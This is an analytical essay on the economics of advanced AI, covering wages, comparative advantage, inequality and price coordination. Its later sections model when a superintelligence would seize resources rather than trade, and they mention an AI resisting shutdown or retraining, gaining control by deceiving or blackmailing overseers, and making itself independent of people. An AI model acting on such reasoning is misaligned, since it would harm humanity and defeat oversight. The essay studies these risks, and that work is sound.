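Smith imagines an AI system that can use a certain amount of computing to do either an hour of medical work worth $1,000 or an hour of electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor does $200 worth of medical work in an hour. To complete the example, suppose the same doctor could do only $50 worth of engineering in that time.

| Value produced in an hour | Medicine | Engineering |
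|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $50 |

The AI is five times as productive as the doctor in medicine and 40 times as productive in engineering. If there is only enough compute for one AI worker, the two produce the most when the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patients. Together they produce $2,200 an hour this way, compared with $1,050 if they swapped jobs. The AI would give up $2,000 of engineering to see patients, while the doctor gives up only $50, so the doctor has the comparative advantage in medicine. A hospital could pay the doctor up to $200 an hour, and perhaps much more if AI made patients rich. Smith suggests that in a society with an average income of $10 million, people would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

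The doctor can earn this much only because compute is limited. A second AI worker could serve as the hospital's doctor, unless somebody still needed another $2,000 worth of engineering. Smith replies that AI can never become plentiful enough to change the result, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it, which would keep raising its opportunity cost. But the opportunity cost of an hour of compute is the value of the least valuable job that compute still does, since that is the job people would drop. If companies can supply more compute for $10 an hour, they will keep adding it until another hour is worth only about $10. Using an hour of compute to see patients would then displace only about $10 of other work, however valuable the best uses of AI were.

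### When companies can add AI workers at will

Let c be the cost of the AI work that replaces one hour of a person's work. If AI does a task just as well as the person, no employer will pay the person more than c an hour. In the example, an hour of compute costs $10 and does as much medical work as the doctor does in five hours, so c is $2 in medicine. In engineering it is 25 cents. The doctor still has the comparative advantage in medicine and earns more there than in engineering, but at most $2 an hour.

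If food and shelter cost the doctor $3 for every hour of work, that wage is below subsistence, even though the principle of comparative advantage still holds. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle is about which worker should do which task, not what anyone earns. Even today, the most that some people with cognitive disabilities could earn on the open market is far below the legal minimum wage.

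A person's work could also be worth nothing. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, observes that most jobs use valuable inputs, such as a delivery van. If a human driver has more accidents than an AI driver, the van's owner may prefer the AI even if the human works for free. For many jobs, AI might also finish the work in less time than it takes to explain it to a person.

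In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defends a more hopeful view, arguing that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. By Tabarrok's definition, a perfect substitute has the same advantage in every task, so an AI system that can replace ten software engineers would also have to be able to replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even people with and without a college degree are not perfect substitutes, since the estimated elasticity of substitution between them is just under 2. When AI's advantage varies between tasks, adding AI workers lets everyone specialise more, so each person produces more.

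But AI's advantage varies in Smith's example too, from fivefold to fortyfold, and the doctor's wage still cannot exceed $2. Uneven advantages protect wages only if c is high in some tasks. Tabarrok also accepts that AI might make the goods people produce so plentiful that their prices fall by more than people's productivity rises.

When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that its argument had always been conditional. People would keep good jobs if something limited the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way, such as a shortage of compute or a law restricting the land and energy that data centres may use. Compute is scarce now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory for AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. If each copy did as much per hour as a person and ran nonstop, they would do the work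 of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 3.5 billion workers worldwide.

A software intelligence explosion could end that scarcity without any new chips. If companies used a 500-fold gain in efficiency to run more copies, the same chips could do the work of at least 70 billion people. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has already been falling about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that AI can do for $50 an hour today would cost less than $4 an hour next year and about 30 cents the year after.

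So far, c is low only for some tasks, because AI cannot yet do most whole jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two that ranked highest on its own index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### What a low wage would buy

Whether workers would be better or worse off depends on prices as well as wages. If AI could produce food and housing very cheaply, $2 might buy more than $50 does now, so a wage of $2 an hour would not necessarily make anyone poor.

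Restrepo does this in a model where AI can do every task with enough compute. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, the wage for a skill that competes with AI is

A × (compute needed to replace the worker)

where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Workers choose the task in which replacing them takes the most compute, as the doctor did by choosing medicine. Wages then stop growing while compute continues to grow, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. If the world had 99 times as much compute as it would take to replace every worker, workers would receive at most 1 percent of income.

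Yet Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to their old production methods, they would produce as much as they did before AI. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must have been adding at least that much before they moved.

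The proof is about total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs farmland, its residents have to outbid companies that want it for data centres or solar panels. Restrepo shows that wages and land rents added together would still rise, but that doesn't protect workers who own no land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's *Discussion* (2025), a response to Restrepo, adds that the proof starts from an economy without AI, while ours is already partly automated. Workers who now benefit from using machines could lose that benefit when the machines can run without them. Wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

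Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how other scarce inputs could lower wages. Output depends on labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are the inputs' shares of income and add up to 1. AI workers count as labour, so copying them increases L. The table keeps technology fixed and uses income shares of 65 percent for labour, 30 percent for capital and 5 percent for land.

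| Change in the economy | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much labour | 20 percent |
| 100 times as much labour and capital | 79 percent |
| A million times as much labour and capital | 50 percent |

Wages would fall most if AI workers multiplied much faster than companies could build factories, roads and equipment, so the largest fall is mainly an effect of speed. The limited supply of land would have a lasting effect on wages, but a small one at first. A doubling of productivity would offset it even after labour and capital had grown a millionfold.

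Barnett thinks that new technology may well keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity can't keep growing indefinitely, since even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, each further increase in AI workers and capital lowers wages again. In an economy of people, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the population would shrink and labour would become scarce. When AI can replace people, wages can fall until they only cover the cost of running AI. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

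### Partial substitutes and the last few tasks

Trammell and Korinek show that the effect on wages depends on whether people still add something that machines do not. If machines are perfect substitutes for people throughout the economy, adding more of them does not change wages. If they are very good but imperfect substitutes, wages rise as machines multiply. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 5, machines that raise output a hundredfold also raise wages about 2.5-fold, although workers' share of income falls to one-fortieth of its previous level.

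A fall in labour's share is therefore poor evidence of falling wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik even estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. Wages rise under stricter conditions when AI workers and people have to share a limited stock of ordinary equipment. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3.

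Trammell and Korinek also describe how better robots could lower wages directly. A farmer can buy either a tractor for a farmhand to drive or a robot that needs no farmhand. As robots improve, farmers buy fewer tractors, and the remaining farmhands produce less. If a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as robots do.

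A fixed supply of land makes rising wages less likely but does not by itself rule them out. If land's share of income stays at 5 percent and all progress goes into machines, wages still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20, which would make AI a nearly perfect substitute for human workers.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model work as a collection of tasks, with machines taking over more complex ones over time. If automation is slow enough compared with the growth of capital, there is always enough for people to do, and wages may rise forever. If machines eventually take over every task, wages rise at first because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Wages then collapse when no such tasks are left. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise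 a robust result but not the low level afterwards, since we cannot infer from data on today's economy what people's work would be worth once machines could do all of it.

The last few tasks to be automated can therefore matter more to wages than all the tasks automated before them. In Bara's example, where physical work remains hard to automate long after cognitive work, workers receive about half of all income for decades, and wages grow with the economy. But that income comes from physical work, so accountants and programmers would have to become builders and nurses.

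Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person to do them. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo expects fewer exceptions. An AI therapist that knew a patient perfectly and was available at any hour might persuade even people who value human contact, and few parents would refuse a sick child much better treatment just because a machine provided it.

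Even a narrow preference for human work could support high wages. Workers now receive roughly 60 percent of output. If output rose a hundredfold and people spent only 5 percent of it on work by other people, total wages would be about eight times as high as today. But Trammell and Korinek note that we cannot predict the price of such services from economic theory, because it depends on future tastes. Tabarrok worries that people might come to spend most of their income on virtual-world status goods that only AI could make.

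### Horses, owners and voters

Pessimists often compare workers to horses. Horses always had a comparative advantage in something, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that their number has fallen by 40 percent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 percent in Europe. They competed with motor vehicles for city land and their keepers' time, both of which, by Smith's account, became more valuable in other uses.

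Tabarrok thinks people are in a better position than horses were when engines replaced them, for three reasons. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, while AI's advantage over people varies by task. People can also use new technology, as a farmer uses a tractor to grow far more food, while horses could not. And people own the machines, so they will spend some of the gains on things that other people make.

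Being able to use tools protects people's wages only while a person with a tool adds something that an AI system with the same tool does not. Ownership is a more lasting difference between people and AI systems, but it protects income more than wages, and only for those who own something. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by the automation company Mechanize, argues that living standards could soar while wages collapsed, because people also receive income from investments. People who have only their labour to sell would need another source of income, such as a pension or a basic income.

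Unlike horses, people can vote, and Smith expects most governments to tax the owners of AI or restrict its use of energy before letting people starve. But governments have not always stopped markets from moving resources away from people who needed them. Smith mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions, which cash-crop farming probably made worse. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that at this point the case for optimism is political rather than economic. That case also assumes that people can still enforce their laws and property rights against AI and its owners.

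### AI as neither labour nor capital

Economists have good reasons to distrust predictions that workers will become worthless. People once feared that immigrants or machines would use up a fixed amount of work, but immigrants also spend money and start companies, and there has always been more work to do. Manufactured goods also tend to get cheaper as factories make more of them. The first observation normally applies to labour and the second to capital.

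An AI system that could learn any job and run a company would combine features of labour and capital. AI workers could find new things worth doing, as immigrants do, which would keep up the demand for more of them. They would also get cheaper as companies made more, as solar panels do. The lower cost would lead to more AI workers, who would find more opportunities and make the next ones cheaper still. Economists who think of AI as capital may expect a tool that makes workers more productive and overlook that it could do without them, while those who think of it as labour may forget that a factory could double the workforce in a year. Some critics conclude that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about advanced AI.

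Some critics also argue that a market for AI workers that can be copied would never reach equilibrium. Economists can answer that supply may equal demand every day while prices and quantities keep changing, as in the housing market of a fast-growing city. Shortages of chips or electricity would also slow the growth in the number of AI workers. Other economists accept that the categories of labor and capital are misleading here, and prefer to divide production into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do it.

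The criticism applies more to many economists' habits than to economic theory. Trammell and Korinek classify AI as capital, but they assume it can replace workers completely and find that labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo's equation measures people and AI in the same unit, compute. Labour economics still applies in both cases. Its ordinary assumptions about competition lead to an extraordinary result because companies can manufacture workers that compete with people. The belief that automation always raises wages in the end could prove wrong, but it comes from two centuries in which machines never took over every task, rather than from theory. The theory would fail if workers were no longer paid what they add to output. This could happen if the owners of AI became powerful enough to set the terms, a possibility that Thompson and colleagues raise.

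### The same wages sooner or later

A slow takeoff could end with the same wages as a fast one. If AI could eventually replace the doctor for $2 an hour, the final wage would be the same whether this took five years or fifty.

Wages could take different paths, and Restrepo compares two extremes. In the first, AI methods exist for many tasks but compute is scarce, so companies automate each task only when they have enough compute. Wages for each skill then change gradually, and total wages rise throughout. In the second, compute is plentiful and companies automate a task as soon as someone invents a method. People whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium for a while, but when AI can do the last task that uses their skill, their wage drops at once to the cost of replacing them.

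A software intelligence explosion would be closer to the second extreme, because new methods would arrive quickly and better software would get more work out of existing chips. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting some tasks and missing abilities limiting others. They cite an estimate that for many visual tasks AI can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If that cost instead fell 13-fold every year, it would fall as far in less than five and a half years as it would in 20 years of halving.

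A fast takeoff would also leave people less time to prepare, since a job could disappear before the first students to train for it graduated. Smith worries that the jobs in which people have a comparative advantage could change faster than workers can retrain. AI might take over medicine for ten years, until compute became more valuable elsewhere and hospitals needed human doctors again, but by then the medical schools would have declined.

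Saving takes time too. A household that saves a tenth of its income and earns a 5 percent return will have more than six years' income after 30 years, but less than four months' income after three years. Returns might be much higher during a takeoff, which would help people who already owned shares or land and widen the gap between them and everyone else.

Governments could act faster than savers if they used systems they already had. In spring 2020, the US government began sending money to most households within weeks of passing a law. But it borrowed that money, and a lasting fall in wages would shrink the income taxes and payroll contributions that pay for pensions and benefits. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out the income from it. Either would require governments to tax or own a large part of the AI industry, and a country without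 data centres or AI companies would have little to tax. *On comparative advantage and AGI* warns that countries that have them might help only their own citizens.

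## Trade, property rights and taking by force

The discussion of wages so far assumes that people can turn down a bad offer and keep what they own. A hospital may offer the doctor only $2 an hour, but it cannot take the doctor's house. Some people hope that similar rules would hold between humanity and a superintelligence. They argue that it would have no need to rob us, because comparative advantage makes trade profitable even between very unequal partners.

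### What Ricardo's example assumes

The economist David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in 1817 with an example about England and Portugal.

| Hours of work needed | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Portugal can make both cloth and wine in fewer hours than England. But if England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, each country still ends up with one unit of each, for less work. England spends 200 hours instead of 220, and Portugal spends 160 instead of 170.

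Portugal is sure to gain from trade only because it can refuse to trade. If England asked too much for its cloth, Portugal could go back to making its own in 170 hours. If England conquered Portugal, the English governor would still tell the Portuguese to make wine, because that is the best use of their labour, but he could ship all of it to England and leave them just enough to live on. Specialising would save as many hours as before, but the Portuguese would be worse off than if they had never met the English.

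Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues that trade would not give a superintelligence a reason to spare Earth. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to pay. Offering him a cookie for the money would not help, since he can buy cookies for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage did not keep horses out of glue factories when cars arrived, or stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land.

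These examples don't refute Ricardo's model, because it compares trade only with isolation. Horses never traded with their owners, because they could not leave. Europeans could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans, as the model implies, but it leaves out conquest, which may benefit the stronger side more than trade does. Comparative advantage is therefore evidence that people would be safe from a superintelligence only if there is some other reason to think they could still refuse its terms.

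### When taking pays more than trading

A party that is free to choose between the two, and cares only about its own gain, will seize rather than trade if

V − C > G

V is the value of what a party can expect to seize. C is the expected cost of the conflict, including what that party might lose. G is the present value of all the future gains from trade that the conflict would end. If the victor could force the losers to keep working, the conflict would end fewer of those gains, so G would be smaller and seizing would be more attractive.

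Choosing between trade and taking by force is an economic calculation, though economists have often neglected it. The words "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, for decades the leading textbook. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer describes two ways of making a living: producing goods to exchange, and taking what others have produced. Each has its own techniques, such as those for farming land and those for capturing it. Hirshleifer calls conflict just as "economic" as trade, because it too involves scarcity, rational choice and an equilibrium between the parties. Economists like to cite Ronald Coase's theorem, which Hirshleifer summarizes as the claim that people never pass up a chance for mutually beneficial exchange. He adds "Machiavelli's Theorem", the claim that nobody passes up a chance to gain at someone else's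 expense.

Economists also have equations for who wins. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, give a common one, in which side A's chance of victory is

ψa^m / (ψa^m + (1 − ψ)b^m)

Here a and b are the resources that A and its opponent put into the conflict. The parameter ψ, between 0 and 1, measures A's built-in advantage, such as better weapons, and is ½ if neither side has one. The exponent m measures how decisive extra resources are. If both sides commit equal resources, A wins half the time when ψ is ½ and 99 percent of the time when ψ is 0.99. To win 99 percent of the time without a built-in advantage, A would need 99 times its opponent's resources if m is 1, but less than five times if m is 3.

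Suppose an AI system controls assets worth 50 and people own assets worth 100. Fighting would cost the AI 10, and if it lost, it would also forfeit its 50. Continued trade is worth 20 to it.

| | Even odds | 99 percent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of what it seizes (V) | 50 | 99 |
| Expected cost of conflict (C) | 35 | 10.5 |
| V − C | 15 | 88.5 |
| Gains from trade (G) | 20 | 20 |

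The AI does better by trading if it has an even chance of taking what it wants by force, but if that chance is 99 percent, trade would have to be worth more than four times as much for the AI to choose it over force.

The two sides might still avoid war. If people knew they would almost certainly lose, they could hand over 69 of their 100, and the AI would be slightly better off than if it had attacked. Skaperdas and Vaidya stress that peace settlements, and even ordinary prices, depend partly on what each side could win by force. A peaceful economy could therefore leave people with very little, and the AI could demand the remaining 31 the next year.

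The usual assumption that owners are secure leaves out a lot even today. According to Skaperdas and Vaidya, the world's governments spend about 2.3 percent of world output on their armed forces, while estimates of what trade restrictions cost an economy range from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. A superintelligence that took what it wanted would end property and markets, and most of applied economics with them, but the inequality would still describe its choice to take.

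### What a sudden lead would change

A sudden lead in capability would affect all three terms. V would rise because an AI system with better technology could get more out of the same land and sunlight than people can. Seizing control would also remove the risk of people switching it off.

How much V matters depends on the AI's goals. A system content with one solar panel would have little to gain from conquest, but Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such a system. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. An AI that cared about people would count harm to them as part of C, and could look after them with few resources. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that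 reaches Earth. But he does not think anyone knows how to make an AI care about people. The inequality takes the AI's goals as given, so it cannot settle what those goals would be.

The cost of conflict would fall if the lead was large and people had no time to respond. Governments and rival companies could acquire similar systems and build defences over fifty years, but probably not over five months. Yet a software intelligence explosion would make AI superhuman at planning well before it had factories of its own. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double even after robots can do all the work, so at first AI would depend on power stations and chip plants that people built and mostly still run. A war that wrecked them would hurt the AI too. The cost of conflict could therefore stay high for some years, unless the AI could take control without much destruction,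 for example by deceiving or blackmailing the people in charge.

Gains from trade would shrink as AI became able to do people's work more cheaply. Fast growth would also make future gains worth less today by raising interest rates. By Hanson's estimate, investors would require a return of about 43 percent a year if the economy grew by 40 percent a year. A steady gain of $1 a year forever is worth $20 today at 5 percent interest, but only $2.30 at 43 percent. Seized factories and chips would hold their value better, since they would earn the higher return themselves. Gains from trade would also hold their value better if they grew as fast as the economy, but that is unlikely once AI can cheaply replace human workers. This effect depends on speed, because an economy that took centuries to reach the same size would have much lower interest rates.

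Rapid change also makes it harder to bargain. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe the "Thucydides Trap", in which a power that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has reason to attack now. Some historians explain the Peloponnesian War and the First World War this way. If people expected an AI to overtake them within months, they would have a strong reason to shut it down immediately, and the AI would have a strong reason to act before they did. The AI could promise not to use its future power, but nobody could make it keep that promise. If the same shift took fifty years, neither side would lose much by waiting another year, and they could keep adjusting the terms of their agreement.

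Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) argues that order can last without anyone to enforce it only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. A fast takeoff could violate both conditions if a small lead in AI proved decisive and human wages fell below subsistence.

### Work that is hard to take by force

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that humans would trade with ants if we could talk to them. This is a reply to people who expect a superintelligence to ignore us, and who often point out that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops and look for leaks inside walls. Grace guesses that a colony of a million would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of sugar a day, much less than a human cleaner charges. We can't get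 this work by force, because we can only kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs. We don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas AI could easily tell us.

Grace is right that a weaker party can offer more than its belongings. Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, and accepting may be easier than removing it. But people are easier to coerce than ants because they understand threats, and slave owners obtained useful work by force for thousands of years. Land, sunlight and chips are also worth taking whether or not their owners are good workers.

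Grace accepts that people will probably become less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but points out that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. During a fast takeoff in software, AI could well need people to build and repair things while robots were scarce. This would give it an incentive to trade for perhaps a few years, until there were enough robots, and an AI that planned ahead might use that time to make itself independent of people.

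### Giving AI the right to make contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law to make trade more attractive. At present, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, and it has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. In each cell, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

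| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not solve it, because if either side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

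But courts can enforce small bargains, so Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each such deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people, such as less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded.

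They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if interest rates are low enough. If each deal is worth less today than the one before, the total may never reach 5,000, however long trade goes on. It gets there only if the value falls by less than 0.06 percent from one deal to the next. With one deal a day, that allows an interest rate of up to about 24 percent a year, well above today's rates but well below Hanson's 43 percent. The payoffs are only illustrative, and more valuable deals would raise the limit, but in an economy growing that fast, future deals would be worth much less today.

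Even with contracts, peace lasts only if both sides expect it to, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking and gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace also requires that neither side can foresee a last deal, because near the end there would be too little future trade to lose by attacking. In a fast takeoff, both sides could easily foresee that trade would end when people had nothing left to sell.

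Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, for which a war with humanity would be risky. They also say that it fails if people have nothing to offer, or if energy limits the AI, because people need energy too. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, while one short of electricity would do better to let them "starve in the dark". Their proposal is most useful in a slow takeoff, where AI might spend decades in the moderate range. In a fast takeoff, AI could pass through that range before a legislature could enact the proposal.

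### Property as a rule that AI might want to keep

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, makes a different case for AI rights in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), one that does not depend on people being useful. He argues that people could live entirely on income from land and shares, and that AI systems would leave them alone to protect the property system the AIs also relied on.

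Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property is worth roughly a trillion dollars in total. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves. They don't, partly because residents of every other state would wonder whether they were next and have less reason to work or invest. Assadi also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

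Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objects that Alaskans resemble other Americans, while people who produce nothing would differ clearly from AI systems that do all the work. The AI systems could therefore take people's property without alarming one another. Assadi answers that any AI system may become obsolete too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, with A the weakest and C the strongest. The A systems still work today but expect to live on their savings once better systems replace them, so they would not want a rule that those who produce nothing lose their property.

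This reply relies most on economics, since it explains respect for property by self-interest alone. Rapid progress even strengthens it in one way, because each generation of AI would expect to become obsolete sooner. But many property systems in history protected only their members. European settlers in America enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while they took land from the people already living there, and few of them seem to have worried that their own land would be taken next. AI systems might also avoid becoming obsolete through upgrades that people could not use. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, but changing a brain is much harder than changing software.

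The argument also depends on there being many AI systems with separate interests, and enough time for them to accumulate property under human law. If one laboratory's system pulled far ahead in a few months, it would have no stronger rival to fear and little need for rules to coordinate with others. Its copies might share the same goals and have no use for property among themselves. Unless the system cared about people, it would be restrained only by what it would lose in a conflict and by how useful people still were to it.

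### Who would own the gains

Even if AI systems reliably obeyed people, force would still matter, because somebody would have to decide which people they obey and make sure that everyone else gets what they are owed.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) predict that once machines can run without workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to the families who started richest and saved the most. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so building more machines reduced what each one earned and raised wages. They argue that once machines no longer need workers, nothing will correct the trend. If two equal fortunes grow by 20 and 15 percent a year, the first will be more than eight times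 as large as the second after 50 years.

Wealth is already much more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US income at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of publicly traded shares at over 0.9. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63. If all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as wealth is now, and would then become more unequal.

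Trammell and Patel recommend a steep worldwide tax on capital. They expect it to be easier to justify than it is today, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But rapid growth would make the tax harder to collect. If a country raises its tax and investors put all their new money elsewhere, they will hold twice as much abroad as at home after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return. The country that attracted the most capital might soon become too rich and too well armed for the others to pressure.

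In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...*, Scott Alexander responds to an essay predicting that today's ranking of fortunes will last forever. He lists ways it might not. AI might kill everyone, or change the world so much that ordinary property loses its meaning. Voters who accept billionaires while capitalism drives growth might also be less patient with immortal, unemployed ones, and tax them until fortunes converged. Alexander thinks this last outcome is quite likely if governments stay in charge, which might happen because AI systems obeyed them over the companies that built them, or because no company was strong enough to overthrow the state. He therefore wonders whether anyone is urging the government to check how an AI is supposed to act, under its developer's written instructions, when the company and the government disagree.

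The arguments in both essays depend on someone enforcing the rules. In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that key assumptions in economic debates about AI often go unstated. Enforcement is easy to overlook because it usually works. A share in a company is a claim that courts will uphold against its managers. But if a board votes to dismiss a chief executive who commands the most capable AI in the world, and the AI obeys the chief executive rather than the law, the vote changes nothing, and the shareholders own only what the chief executive decides to give them.

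The inequality applies to that chief executive, or to a president in the same position, as much as to an AI with goals of its own. V is everyone else's property. Until now, C has been high because a ruler has needed soldiers, police and officials willing to carry out orders. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robotic army would remove this check. They suggest ordinary people could keep some power if they remained able to cause damage, even when they were no longer needed for production. This might preserve democracy, but it would mean leaving many people able to do serious harm, and better defences could remove that power.

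In a takeoff lasting many years, courts, tax offices and armies could adopt AI alongside companies, and might still be able to enforce the law against any one owner. If the takeoff happened within a few months inside a single laboratory, ownership would depend less on who held the shares than on whose orders the AI was already following when the takeoff began.

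## Whether prices would still guide production

Whoever controls the chips and power stations after a takeoff will still have to decide what to make with them. Today, millions of buyers and sellers each decide a small part of what the economy produces, and they coordinate their plans mainly by watching prices.

### What prices do and why firms exist

The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and firms that use tin start to economise on it without needing to know which happened. Some switch to other metals, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who don't know what caused it.

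Hayek thought that no central office could guide production as well as prices do, because much useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper may know which steamers are about to leave half empty, but the ships would sail before a ministry could count the empty space.

Hayek also observed that economic problems arise only when something changes, since nobody needs a new plan while events go as expected. By that reasoning, a fast takeoff would create more economic problems than any earlier period. But prices that people change only every few months would guide production poorly during a takeoff. AI systems that traded with each other could change their prices every second, so prices in their markets might keep up.

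Even now, prices do not guide all production. Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that a worker usually moves from one department to another because a manager says so, not because the other department offers a higher wage. He argued that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production, because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each job, and a long-term contract cannot specify everything they will need. An employer can instead hire people once and direct them as needs arise.

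Managers make more mistakes as they take on more, which is why one giant firm does not run everything. A firm therefore grows until arranging one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it through the market. Coase noted that an invention can move this boundary in either direction. The telephone made it easier to supervise a distant branch, but also to buy from a distant supplier. AI could supervise a million workers or negotiate a contract in a second. Markets would shrink only if AI reduced the cost of management by more than it reduced the cost of trading.

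In the extreme case, a single AI system would manage the entire economy and market prices would disappear. That could happen if one system got far enough ahead of all the others.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the in-person debate. Both men expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Hanson thought past trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, after which the whole world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky expected one AI system to far surpass everything else within weeks or even hours.

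Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

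A project that needs so much from other people has to trade with them, and its suppliers and customers share in the gains. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, complained that visions of the future often assume unrealistic self-sufficiency, although the worldwide division of labour made people rich. He also thought that leads had become less decisive over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly because knowledge leaked more easily.

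Yudkowsky replied that every earlier feedback loop had left the human brain unchanged. Scientists had better tools and methods than the first farmers, but essentially the same brains. Engelbart's tools could not redesign his brain. An AI system that understood its own code, he argued, could improve the intelligence that was making the improvements.

Yudkowsky also expected the gains to stay inside one project. AI programs in 2008 had very different designs, and he could hardly imagine two of them exchanging what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program that separately formed a concept of an apple might represent it in incompatible ways. It would be much easier for an AI to modify its own code than to sell the change to a system built differently. Any AI that could adapt other systems' improvements to its own design would already be able to do AI research, so he thought the takeoff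 would probably have started before such trade became common.

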